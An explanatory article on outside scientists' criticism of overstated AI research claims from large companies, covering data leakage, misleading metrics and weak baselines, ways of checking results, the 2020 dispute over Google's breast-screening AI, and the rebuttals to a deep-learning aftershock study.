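# Scientific criticism of overstated AI claims from large companies

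## What counts as an overstated claim, and how outsiders can check one

Large technology companies produce many of the best-known results in artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2020, other scientists have published objections to some of these results, in fields from cancer screening and computer-chip design to materials, biology and mathematics. In an early example, researchers complained in a 2020 *Nature* commentary that Google had released too little information about its breast-screening system for outsiders to check it.

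Critics usually allege an overclaim, which is a statement about a system that goes further than the evidence offered for it. A company can overclaim and later turn out to be right. Critics can also make the opposite error, an underclaim, which is a statement that a system can do less than the evidence shows.

### How companies came to lead AI research

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training a strong one takes data, skilled staff and computing power. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, companies pulled ahead of universities on all three. Their customers supply more data than any university can collect. In 2020, for example, people sent roughly 100 billion WhatsApp messages a day. Companies also hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs that year, up from 21% in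 2004.

The clearest evidence of the staffing trend comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019. In 2021, the top 1% of earners made $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia. Researchers who left academia for good wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out several times as many patents, so the people who know how leading systems work are increasingly people who publish less. The shift of new graduates toward industry may have stopped, though. Industry took about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, and the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* shows that all the growth in their numbers since 2022 went to academia.

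*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, but the shift is large, and the dataset probably misses company machines more often than public ones.

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models in 2025, 87 from industry and one from academia. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, on grounds such as record performance or heavy citation, so the count covers only prominent models. Yet industry wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while academia wrote 68.1%. Plenty of people are qualified to criticise a company's result, but they lack access, since 80 of the 95 models were released without their training code.

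### A scientific report and a product announcement in one document

In most sciences some years pass between a finding and a product, but in AI the gap can be very short. Brookings gives the example of the Transformer, a design for language-processing models. Google researchers published it as basic research in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost at once. A paper describing a new method may therefore also be the first public description of a product.

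The two functions call for different evidence. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, distinguishes the reader who wants to know whether to use a model from the reader who wants to know which idea made it better. A table of scores for finished models helps the first reader but is of little use to the second. Many of these documents are also released as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before or without journal peer review. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, company model reports often look like scientific preprints but leave out basic details of method.

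Commercial interest can also shape a result without anyone faking anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that company scientists generally need approval to publish, which makes favourable findings easier to publish. The paper also shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing a statistical threshold. They judge a finding partly by its p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none. Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1 as evidence that its platform improved well-being. A collaboration studying possible harms to the 2020 US election used a stricter rule, which corrects for the number of outcomes tested. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result did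 not count as significant. Either rule is defensible, and correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the difference does not show that anyone acted in bad faith.

Financial ties between universities and companies are also common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but does not treat that as a fault in itself.

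### The assumption that the product works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that policymakers and ethicists ask whether an AI system is fair, explainable or dangerously capable, but seldom ask whether it works at all. Raji and colleagues call this tendency to take for granted that a system works the functionality assumption. They think it matters because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its costs.

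"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" challenges the assumption that AI products work. It draws on a journalists' database of more than 800 AI incidents, narrowed to 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself failed. It sorts these into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, which include overclaims. In 2018, for example, Microsoft announced Chinese-to-English translation as accurate as that of humans. When outside researchers compared whole documents instead of isolated sentences, and used expert translators as the human standard, the machine translations no longer matched the human ones. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that, according to former employees, was mostly done by human accountants.

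The 2022 paper collects failures and leaves out successes, so it cannot show how often AI products fail. Its negative assessment of language models also concerns systems that are now several generations old. Neither limitation affects the paper's question of whether anyone has shown that a product works.

### Where a claim can go further than its evidence

A claim can overstate what was measured, how the result compares with others, how broadly the conclusion applies, or how new the work is and how much credit it deserves. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

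Most measurements in AI use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and the company reports 70%, but 400 of the questions were in the training data with their answers. The model got all 400 of those right and 300 of the other 600, so its score on questions that were not in the training data is 50%. This is called data leakage, which happens when information from the test set reaches the model during training and inflates its score. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists subtler forms than copied questions, such as putting records from one patient into both the training and the test set, or predicting high blood pressure from a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs.

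A measurement can also be correct but mean less than it seems to. Medical papers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives three patients with a disease scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three patients without it scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

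The AUC measures only how well a model's scores rank sick people above healthy ones, so it does not depend on how rare the disease is. Rarity matters a great deal for a screening programme, however. A model with an AUC of 0.89 might, at one setting, catch 80% of sick people and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, that gives 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. A paper could fairly report this AUC, but it would be overclaiming if it said the model "reliably identifies patients with the disease".

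A company can overstate an improvement by comparing its system with a poorly adjusted baseline, the existing method used for comparison. Suppose a company's forecasting system has an average error of 8 units and the baseline has 12, so the company announces a one-third cut in error. But its staff spent months adjusting their own system and ran the baseline with default settings. When someone who knows the baseline well spends an afternoon adjusting it, its error drops to 8.5, and the improvement shrinks to about 6%. Copying a competitor's score from the competitor's own paper is a related weakness, because the test conditions may have differed.

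A claim can be overstated by generalizing beyond the cases tested. If a system finds 90 of 100 cancers at the hospital that supplied its training images, but 70 of 100 at a hospital with different scanners, then "detects 90% of cancers" is true at the first hospital but not the second. External validation checks for this problem by testing the finished system on people or cases from places that played no part in building it. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) describe a larger leap, from a benchmark score to a promised benefit for society, and argue that much machine-learning research treats the score as sufficient evidence of that benefit.

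A company can also overstate how much a new component contributed to a gain. For example, a new model scores 80 where its predecessor scored 74, and the company attributes the gain to a new component, but the new model also had twice the training data. When someone retrains it without the component and changes nothing else, it scores 79, so five of the six points came from something else. Researchers call this test an ablation. Türkoğlu looked for ablations in 40 reports on openly released language models and found properly controlled ones for 19 of 73 claims of novelty; 34 of the claims had no comparison. Language models classified the claims and no human has checked their work, so the figures are approximate.

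### Ways of checking, from cheapest to dearest

How thoroughly an outsider can check a claim depends on what the company shares. Semmelrock and colleagues distinguish four levels: a written description only, a description plus code, a description plus data, or all three.

Two critics who both report that a result "did not reproduce" may have done quite different things, because definitions of the term vary. Here, reproducibility means getting the reported result again from the original authors' code and data, and replication means testing the same claim with a new implementation or new data. These definitions are close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), whose committee had to set its own because disciplines disagree. The ACM, the main computing society, defines the terms differently, and *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability,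 Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies* (2023) gives the definitions side by side.

In rough order of cost, the options are these:

1. Read the paper closely. This takes days and needs nobody's permission. A reader can show that the conclusion does not follow from the reported numbers, or that the description omits something essential. Reading alone cannot establish how the system performs.

2. Inspect what the system produced. If a company publishes a list of new materials or a mathematical proof, a specialist can judge it without touching the model. One gap that nobody can repair defeats a proof. One bad entry in a list of thousands does not defeat the list, so the critic needs a fair sample.

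3. Rerun the released code or re-analyse the released data. This is the test of reproducibility, and the natural way to find leakage or to try a better baseline. A matching result proves less than people expect. As Semmelrock and colleagues note, the same code run on the same data will repeat any mistake in either.

4. Try the finished system on new cases. The critic needs access to the product and some cases with known answers. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) did this in 2018 with Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, and found that it falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to a database of police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, above the default that the ACLU had used. Raji and colleagues answer that Amazon's own promotion of the service had used 80% or 85%. A test like this is strong evidence about the system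 as the tester configured it, and the argument moves to whether that was the right configuration.

5. Rebuild the system from its description. This can take months and a great deal of computing power. Success is very good evidence for the claim, because the new version does not inherit the original's bugs. Failure is harder to read. The original may be wrong, or the rebuilders may have missed a detail that the paper left out, and the National Academies stress that finding out which takes further work.

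The check that takes the most work is not always the most decisive. An outsider with access to the data can find a leaked test set in an afternoon, and that can settle a claim that would still be in dispute after a year spent rebuilding the system.

### "Cannot be checked" and "false"

Suppose a company reports that an internal model has halved the electricity its data centres use for cooling, but releases neither the model nor the meter readings. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute the claim, so the right description is "not independently tested", whether the true saving is 50% or nothing.

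A reader still has some grounds for doubt, including selective publication and the track record of similar claims. Türkoğlu cites an experiment in which Narang and colleagues put many proposed improvements to the Transformer into one shared implementation and found that most did not help there. If most claims of a given kind fail when tested, an untested one deserves less than full belief. It may still be right, as some of the improvements did help in that experiment. Secrecy does not prove that a company has something to hide, since patient privacy and trade secrets are both honest reasons for withholding material.

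The burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim. A critic who says that outsiders cannot verify a result is commenting on the evidence, and can be right even if the system works. If the critic also says that the system does not work, that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

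## Judging the published record: the 2020 Nature commentary on Google's breast-screening AI

The critics of Google's breast-screening system used the easiest check available, a close reading of the published paper. They listed what another team would need to repeat the work and looked for each item in the text. They did not run any code or test the system on new patients.

### What Google's researchers reported

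Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early. The radiologists who read these X-rays, called mammograms, miss some cancers and recall some healthy women for further tests. In January 2020, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues said in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* that their AI system made fewer errors of both kinds. Most of the authors worked for Google Health or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

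The system combined three neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The team's "lesion model" examined a suspicious area, the "breast model" examined one breast, and the "case model" examined a woman's whole set of images.

The team tested the system on old mammograms it had held back from development. The UK test set was a random tenth of the women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these 25,856 women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The US test set came from a single academic hospital. Of its 3,097 women, 686 were diagnosed within 27 months. Cancer was far more common in the US set because the team had included every woman who had a biopsy there and only a sample of the rest. The team weighted the results to correct for this.

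The long follow-up is one of the study's strengths. If a radiologist misses a tumour, nobody takes a biopsy, and a record that ends after a year shows a healthy woman. An AI system that spots the tumour is then scored as raising a false alarm. McKinney and colleagues therefore extended the follow-up past the next round of screening, which gave a second chance to find the cancer. But the longer follow-up also counts some cancers that began to grow after the mammogram, which no reader could have seen. Partly for this reason, the US radiologists appear to have caught only about 48% of the cancers.

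The table gives the main results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the UK first reader and for the main comparison with US radiologists.

| Compared with | False alarms among healthy women | Missed cancers |
|---|---|---|
| UK first reader | 1.2 fewer (0.3 to 2.1 fewer) | 2.7 fewer (from 3 more to 8.5 fewer) |
| UK second reader | Not inferior | Not inferior |
| UK joint decision | Not inferior | Not inferior |
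| US radiologist | 5.7 fewer (2.6 to 8.6 fewer) | 9.4 fewer (4.5 to 13.9 fewer) |
| US radiologist, with the system trained on UK data only | 3.5 fewer | 8.1 fewer |

In Britain, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion settles disagreements. The system did not beat that joint decision but was "not inferior" to it, meaning that the data ruled out, at the usual statistical standard, the system being more than five percentage points worse. Five percent of the 414 cancers is about 21 women, so a "not inferior" system could still be worse by enough to matter to patients.

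An outside research organisation also had six US radiologists read 500 of the American cases. A quarter of the women had cancer, far more than in real screening, which makes differences easier to detect. The system's AUC was 0.115 higher than the average radiologist's, meaning it correctly ranked about 11 or 12 more of every hundred pairs of a woman with cancer and a woman without. The radiologists could see earlier mammograms and patient histories where available, and the system could not. But not all six had specialist training in breast imaging, and the team acknowledged that more specialised readers might have done better.

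Finally, the team simulated a version of the British procedure in which the second radiologist reads a mammogram only when the AI's result differs from the first radiologist's. The two results differed in 12% of cases, so this would save 88% of the second radiologist's work. The accuracy was not inferior to the usual procedure's.

McKinney and colleagues did not release the training code. They said releasing it was infeasible because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They also said their written methods were detailed enough for others to replicate the work with publicly available software, and this was the claim the critics mainly disputed.

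### The missing settings

Thirty-one critics, including the well-known statisticians Robert Tibshirani, Trevor Hastie and John Ioannidis, sent their objections to *Nature* on 1 February 2020, a month after Google's paper came out. The journal published them on 14 October as a Matters Arising, its format for peer-reviewed criticism of its own papers. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) argued in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that small details of code can change a model's results a great deal, and that a description in words can hide those details. In their view, researchers who withhold their code therefore have to give a complete description, and Google's was incomplete.

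The critics' evidence was a table of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training starts. Of the 16 entries that apply, they found seven in the paper, called one unclear and marked eight as missing.

| Setting | Breast model | Lesion model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | Missing | Missing |
| Learning rate schedule | Stated | Missing | Missing |
| Optimizer | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | Missing |
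| Momentum | Does not apply | Missing | Does not apply |
| Batch size | Unclear | 4 | 2 |
| Epochs | 120,000 | Missing | Missing |

These matter because of how training works. The computer runs a few mammograms with known outcomes through the network, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of each move. In a toy network with one parameter, *w*, and an error of *w*², the best value is 0. The slope of the error is 2*w*, and each step subtracts the learning rate times that slope. Starting from *w* = 1, a rate of 0.1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, approaching 0. A rate of 1.1 gives −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, so the error grows at every step.

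Momentum adds a fraction of the previous parameter update to each new one. If the fraction is 0.9 and the slope stays constant, the updates grow to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times their original size, and at 0.99 they grow to a hundred times. So even if Google had published the lesion model's learning rate, a reader could not have worked out how far the parameters were moving without also knowing the momentum.

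The optimizer is the rule for updating the network's parameters from the slopes. Adam, the optimizer used for the breast model, adapts the size of the update for each parameter separately, so a learning rate that suits Adam can be quite wrong for another optimizer. The schedule changes the learning rate during training, usually lowering it so that the network can settle. Batch size is the number of examples used for each update, and small batches make the updates more erratic. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. The network does not learn enough in too few epochs, but after too many it can start to memorise its training images and do worse on new ones.

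The critics' table lists 120,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, for the breast model. That would be extraordinary with tens of thousands of mammograms, so the number is more likely a count of individual training steps. If so, a group of experts misread a setting that Google had disclosed, which supports their point about the limits of describing a model in words.

They also objected that Google had not disclosed its augmentation settings. Augmentation means altering training images at random, for example by flipping, rotating or stretching them, so that the network learns to ignore such differences. The amount of alteration matters because, although a mirror image of a breast still looks like a breast, heavy distortion could erase the tiny specks of calcium that sometimes mark a tumour. Two teams with different settings would train their networks on different images even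 if they started from the same files.

These gaps would not have stopped a capable team from building a similar system, since such teams routinely find good settings by trial and error. But if the rebuilt system had done worse than Google's, the missing settings would have left the reason unclear. Without learning rates, the description also plainly fell short of Google's assurance about its written methods, in either wording. In the accepted manuscript, Google promised enough detail to "allow independent replication", while the critics quote a slightly softer "support replication" from the printed version.

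Independent evidence also suggested that written descriptions are often not enough to reproduce even steps much simpler than training a network. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that used the same intensive-care database to predict deaths. The reviewers tried to reconstruct each study's patient group from the published criteria. For more than half of the studies, their count differed from the reported number of patients by over 25%.

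### What Google could have released instead

Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that patient data are hard to share, so they proposed several steps short of full release. Each would have let outsiders check something different.

The simplest option was to publish the code even if it would not run outside Google. Readers could then have looked for mistakes in how the team prepared images or divided patients between training and testing. Google could also have put the code in a container, a package that bundles a program with the other software it needs. It could have supplied a few artificial examples or a small public set of mammograms, which would not have shown how accurate the system was but would have shown exactly what happens to an image before it reaches the network.

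Releasing the fitted model, meaning the networks with their trained parameters, would have helped much more. Any hospital with mammograms and known outcomes could then have tested it. This is called external validation, and it is the most informative test of a medical system. The critics recognised that a model might reveal something about the patients whose images were used to train it, and suggested differential privacy as a remedy.

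Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a calculation on many people's data. In its standard form, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number that the researchers choose. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an attacker learns very little about whether a particular woman was in the data. The guarantee comes from random noise, which deep-learning researchers normally add during training and which tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. Google would therefore have had to train a new and probably less accurate system, and testing it would not quite have tested the published one, a difficulty the critics did not address.

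The commentary's most practical suggestion was to release the system's predictions along with the correct labels. The file would have had about 29,000 rows, one for each woman in the two test sets, with the system's score and whether she turned out to have cancer. Statisticians could have used it to recalculate every accuracy figure and try other thresholds for flagging a case. The file could not have exposed data leakage, since leaked test cases produce ordinary-looking scores, but it would have been easy to produce and would have contained no images.

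If none of this was possible, the critics wanted trained, independent investigators to at least be able to see the data and verify the analysis. They pointed to genomics, where researchers have shared sensitive data and complicated code for decades under rules that the field enforces. In health research, *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine* reported that all the papers accepted so far linked to their code and explained how to get the data.

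Google's secrecy was nevertheless typical of its field. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that only 15.8% of those from 2017 to 2023 had shared any code. The rate for the 200 later studies, calculated from the review's figures, was 19%. The critics did not deny that this was the norm, but they argued that research with lives at stake should meet a higher standard and that journals should insist on it.

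In the sentence that drew most of the attention, the critics wrote that Google's authors had turned a scientific publication into "a promotion of a closed technology" by failing to share key materials. This charge is harsher than the rest of the commentary and hard to reconcile with parts of the original paper, which reported that the system failed to beat the existing British procedure and showed a case that all six radiologists caught and the system missed. An advertisement would not normally include either. The charge is fairer if it refers only to verification, since readers had to take the system's performance on trust.

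The critics also acknowledged that the study showed the potential of AI in medical imaging and that its authors had properly disclosed the limits on its data, and they thanked them for answering questions promptly and openly. In a press release from UHN (2020), the Toronto hospital network where he works, Benjamin Haibe-Kains called the study "beautiful" on paper and in theory, but said it had little or no scientific value if others could not learn from it. The critics did not allege in the commentary that the reported accuracy was wrong.

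### Google's reply

*Nature* printed the commentary by Haibe-Kains and colleagues alongside a reply by seven Google employees. They began by conceding the critics' most specific complaint, that the original paper had omitted hyperparameters. They thanked the critics for pointing this out and supplied the settings, with more detail on augmentation, in an Addendum to the paper.

Google had the stronger argument about data access. Any researcher could apply to use OPTIMAM, the database behind the UK results, and another group had already published work based on it. The original paper had explained how to apply, but the critics described both datasets only as "under license". The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with one trusted partner, so Google had no right to pass them on.

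Neither side pointed out that all the large improvements, and the contest with the six radiologists, came from the American data, which outsiders could not get. Researchers could apply for the British data, but the improvements there were much smaller. For an approved researcher, the main obstacle to reproducing the British half of the study was the missing training code, which Google could have released without asking any hospital.

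Google's defence of keeping the code private was weaker. Its researchers pointed out in October that much of the system relied on components Google had already released, including standard image-recognition networks and an augmentation library. They described much of the rest as code for moving data in and out and for coordinating Google's computers, and judged it "of scant scientific value". But code that handles data is where one would look for data leakage. Google's reason had also changed since January, when it said the code was too entangled with its internal systems to release. Both reasons may have been true, but neither explains why outsiders should not see the code.

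The Google team gave four reasons for not releasing a ready-to-run model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and someone might use an unapproved device on patients. The law had not yet settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm. Developing medical technology had to remain "a sustainable venture", as it is for makers of drugs and hospital equipment. Attackers might also extract information about the training data from a model's parameters.

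The device and liability arguments are good reasons to keep a cancer detector off a public website, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a few hospitals that would sign an agreement to use it only for research. A study summarized in Physician's Weekly tested three commercial mammography systems on 739 women with cancer and 8,066 without. With each system set to raise as many false alarms as the radiologists did, one caught 81.9% of the cancers and the other two about 67%, while the first radiologist caught 77.4%. Outsiders can evidently test a commercial product without its maker publishing the code, and the differences between these systems are a good reason to run such tests.

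The commercial argument was at least frank. A company that spends heavily on a medical product naturally wants to keep competitors from copying it, and drug makers do not give away their products either. Still, a good business reason for secrecy is not evidence that the product works. Making the argument also meant conceding part of the critics' charge, that Google was describing a technology it intended to keep closed.

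The concern about attacks on the model's parameters is sound. Networks often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so an attacker who already has a woman's mammogram may be able to use the difference to infer that she was a patient at a particular hospital. Google's researchers called protecting such models a subject of active research and cited work on differential privacy, the remedy the critics themselves proposed. Given the drawbacks of that remedy, caution about a public release was reasonable in 2020.

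None of these arguments is a strong reason to withhold predictions and labels, and the reply did not mention the proposal to release them. It said only that the researchers approached sharing anything derived from patient data "with an abundance of caution", even after removing names. It also did not offer to let independent investigators check the analysis of the American data. These requests were the cheapest the critics made, and would have been the hardest for Google to refuse on grounds of safety or cost.

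Both sides had financial interests. The Google authors owned company stock. Haibe-Kains advised Altis Labs, and two other critics received consulting fees from Altis Labs or Onc.AI and held shares in them. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review that recounts the dispute, identifies another critic, Joelle Pineau, as a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory as well as at McGill University, though *Nature* listed only academic affiliations. These interests may help explain why people wrote, but they have no bearing on whether a learning rate was missing, which anyone could check.

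### How others told the story

*AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covered other concerns that experts had when the original paper came out in January. The radiologist Etta Pisano, who wrote *Nature*'s accompanying commentary, found the study impressive, mainly for the size of its datasets. She warned that a system which flags things radiologists cannot see might lead to more women having further tests, and that hospitals would need a way to notice if its accuracy declined. László Tabár, another radiologist, wanted to know about the dangerous tumours that mammograms show least clearly. Both were asking whether the system would help patients, and they could not have learned that from the missing hyperparameters.

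The October commentary moved the discussion to secrecy, and some of the coverage went further than the critics had. VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say* reported that scientists disputed the system's claimed advantage in finding cancers, which the commentary had not done. It also raised the possibility that augmentation had biased the results by putting several versions of the same patient into the data. Augmentation deliberately produces altered copies of training images, and these could have inflated the score only if they had reached the test set, which McKinney and colleagues reported keeping separate. *Pushing for reproducible research*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, stayed closer to the critics' complaint and repeated Haibe-Kains's comparison with a cake recipe that lists the ingredients but leaves out the amounts.

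In November *MIT Technology Review* used the dispute to open an article about a replication crisis in AI. The magazine called the critics' response "damning", according to the extract in *AI is wrestling with a replication crisis*, posted by Harvard AIM, a laboratory whose members had helped write the commentary. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* records that Haibe-Kains told the magazine the problem was a trend over several years rather than this one study. He also said that the paper had "nothing to do with science", a much stronger judgement than the one he had signed in *Nature*. Pineau was more forgiving, and said that AI had become an experimental science only in the past decade. On that view, its researchers were still learning habits that older sciences take for granted.

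The word "crisis" usually refers to a field in which scientists repeat published experiments and often get different results. VentureBeat cited a 2016 poll in which 70% of 1,500 scientists said they had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. The complaint about Google's study was that nobody could properly try to repeat it, and no attempt had failed, so the word needs some care here. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* still used the case as its example of alleged advances that rest on flimsy evidence. A study of nearly 29,000 women with years of follow-up is not flimsy evidence, although outsiders could not get the American data behind its most striking results.

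### What the documents alone could settle

The critics' finding that the description was incomplete was easy for others to confirm, and it produced a correction.

The critics could also have questioned one of the paper's headline numbers. The abstract by McKinney and colleagues lists a 2.7% reduction in missed cancers in the UK alongside three other improvements, without distinguishing it from them. The confidence interval for that figure runs from 3 percentage points worse to 8.5 points better. Among 414 cancers, the best estimate is about 11 more caught, but the data are consistent with anything from 12 more missed to 35 more caught. The body of the paper correctly treats the result only as evidence that the system was not inferior. AuntMinnie nevertheless reported the 2.7% as a decrease without qualification, and the co-author Jeffrey De Fauw wrote on a personal website that the system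 detects breast cancer "better than human experts" in both countries. The published tables show that this is an overclaim for Britain, where the system had fewer false alarms than the first reader but no proven advantage over the second reader or the joint decision.

Readers could not tell from McKinney and colleagues' paper how well the system works. Even a perfect description of the training would not have shown whether some test images had leaked into it, because researchers can only describe what they believe they did. Hospitals also could not have predicted from it how the system would perform on their own equipment, since nearly all the images came from machines made by one company, Hologic. The researchers themselves called for tests on other manufacturers' machines and for studies that follow new patients through screening. The NHS studies of Google's system did not appear until 2026.

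## Re-analysing the data: simple models and leaked test sets

When a study's data are public, critics can try a simpler method on the same data or check whether the test cases were really new. Outsiders did one or the other in three disputes over work by Google and DeepMind.

### Deep learning and aftershocks

A large earthquake, or mainshock, usually sets off smaller ones nearby, called aftershocks. Seismologists have good rules for how many aftershocks to expect and how quickly they die away, but where they will strike is harder to predict. The classic approach is to calculate how the mainshock changed the stress in the surrounding rock. Under the Coulomb criterion, a fault moves closer to slipping if the force along it rises or the pressure clamping it shut falls.

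In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues at Harvard and Google used a neural network instead. They divided the rock around 118 mainshocks, out to 100 km from the fault and down to 50 km, into cubes five kilometres across. The network predicted which cubes would contain at least one aftershock within a year. For each cube it received 12 numbers: the sizes of the six independent components of the stress change, and the same six with minus signs. It had six layers of 50 artificial neurons and 13,451 parameters. The team trained it on about three quarters of the mainshocks and tested it on the rest.

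The two scores in the abstract were the AUCs on the test set, 0.849 for the network and 0.583 for the Coulomb criterion. *Nature*'s own news headline was that AI "nails" aftershock prediction. The paper itself also reported a more modest result for precision, the share of flagged cubes that contained an aftershock, which was 6% for the network and 3% for Coulomb. False alarms far outnumbered correct ones despite the high AUC, as in screening for a rare disease, because fewer than 2% of the training cubes contained any aftershocks.

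The team had released its code and used public data, so Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo, two researchers in Zurich, could repeat the whole analysis. They got the same AUC. As Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, explain, they then replaced the network with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that predecessors of today's seismologists could have fitted decades ago:

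P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ *x*))

Here P is the predicted probability that a cube contains an aftershock, and *x* is a single number summarising the stress change there, such as the sum of the absolute values of its six components. The logarithm makes each tenfold increase in stress change count equally. β₁ sets how much each tenfold increase raises the prediction, and β₀ sets the level of stress at which the probability passes one half. The outer part of the formula keeps the result between 0 and 1. The paper's title refers to the fact that a single artificial neuron can do this calculation.

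Their second model dropped stress altogether. It used the distance *r* from the cube to the ruptured fault and the average distance *d* that the fault slipped, both in metres:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

For a fault that slipped one metre, this gives a probability of 0.71 at 10 km and 0.33 at 50 km. Quadrupling the slip has the same effect as halving the distance. The probabilities rank the cubes well, but they are far too high to take literally because the training data held equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks.

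| Method | Fitted parameters | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress change | 0 | 0.583 | 3% |
| Maximum change in shear stress | 0 | 0.847 | Not given |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 | 6% (5.4% when rerun) |
| Logistic regression, one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression, distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 | 5.4% |

The AUC depends only on how a method ranks the cubes, and the first formula ranks them exactly as *x* does for any β₀ and any positive β₁. The stress measure would therefore get the same AUC without training, which makes the comparison 13,451 parameters against none rather than against two. A figure in the 2018 paper already showed this, with AUCs of about 0.847 for two simple stress measures. According to Mignan and Broccardo, the same group had reported similar scores for such measures in 2017.

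The network beat the Coulomb criterion, but nothing in the data shows that the task needed deep learning. In the original team's extra tests, the network usually scored slightly higher than the simple measures, but it scored lower, at 0.833 against 0.838, when the team left out the deepest cubes.

Mignan (2019) offers an explanation in *Forecasting aftershocks*. Deep networks are most useful for data such as images, where the pattern depends on how hundreds of pixels relate to each other. The aftershock team had treated each cube as a separate row in a table with 12 columns, so the network could not use the pattern across neighbouring cubes. Aftershocks also mostly just become less common with distance from the fault, as seismologists already knew.

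*Nature* published a version of the criticism in October 2019 as a Matters Arising, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Brendan Meade, the original study's senior author. Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019) quotes Meade as saying that a simpler model's ability to approximate the network was "a core result of our paper". The study did report that each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecasts for idealised faults, and presented this as a physical insight that the network had made possible.

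This is a fair defence of using a network to look for a simple formula, but it doesn't justify an abstract that compares the network with a baseline scoring 0.583 when the same paper contained one scoring 0.847. The insight is also less secure than it looked. The successful stress measures are all high near the fault and low far away, and distance and slip predict aftershocks at least as well, so these data cannot show that stress matters rather than just nearness to the fault.

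### The charge of leakage

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, had already contacted *Nature* with a more serious accusation. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah (2019) criticised the model as needlessly complicated and alleged data leakage. The network's AUC was much higher on the test set than on the training set, which he considered a warning sign because a model normally does better on the examples used to fit it.

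A test score higher than the training score is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of leakage. A network that has memorised leaked cases should do about as well on them as it did in training, not better. An easier test set would explain the gap more simply, and earthquakes differ a lot in difficulty. The network's AUC was 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake. DeVries and colleagues had also put all the data from any one mainshock on the same side of the split, which prevents the most obvious kind of leak. But if two mainshocks struck near each other within a year, some aftershocks could count for both, and data could still leak if the two mainshocks were on opposite sides of the split.

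A raw stress measure has no parameters and so cannot memorise anything, yet it scores an AUC of 0.847 on the test set. Leakage may have helped the network match that score, but a model can reach about 0.85 without leakage. Shah's complaint about the choice of model was therefore stronger than the one about leakage.

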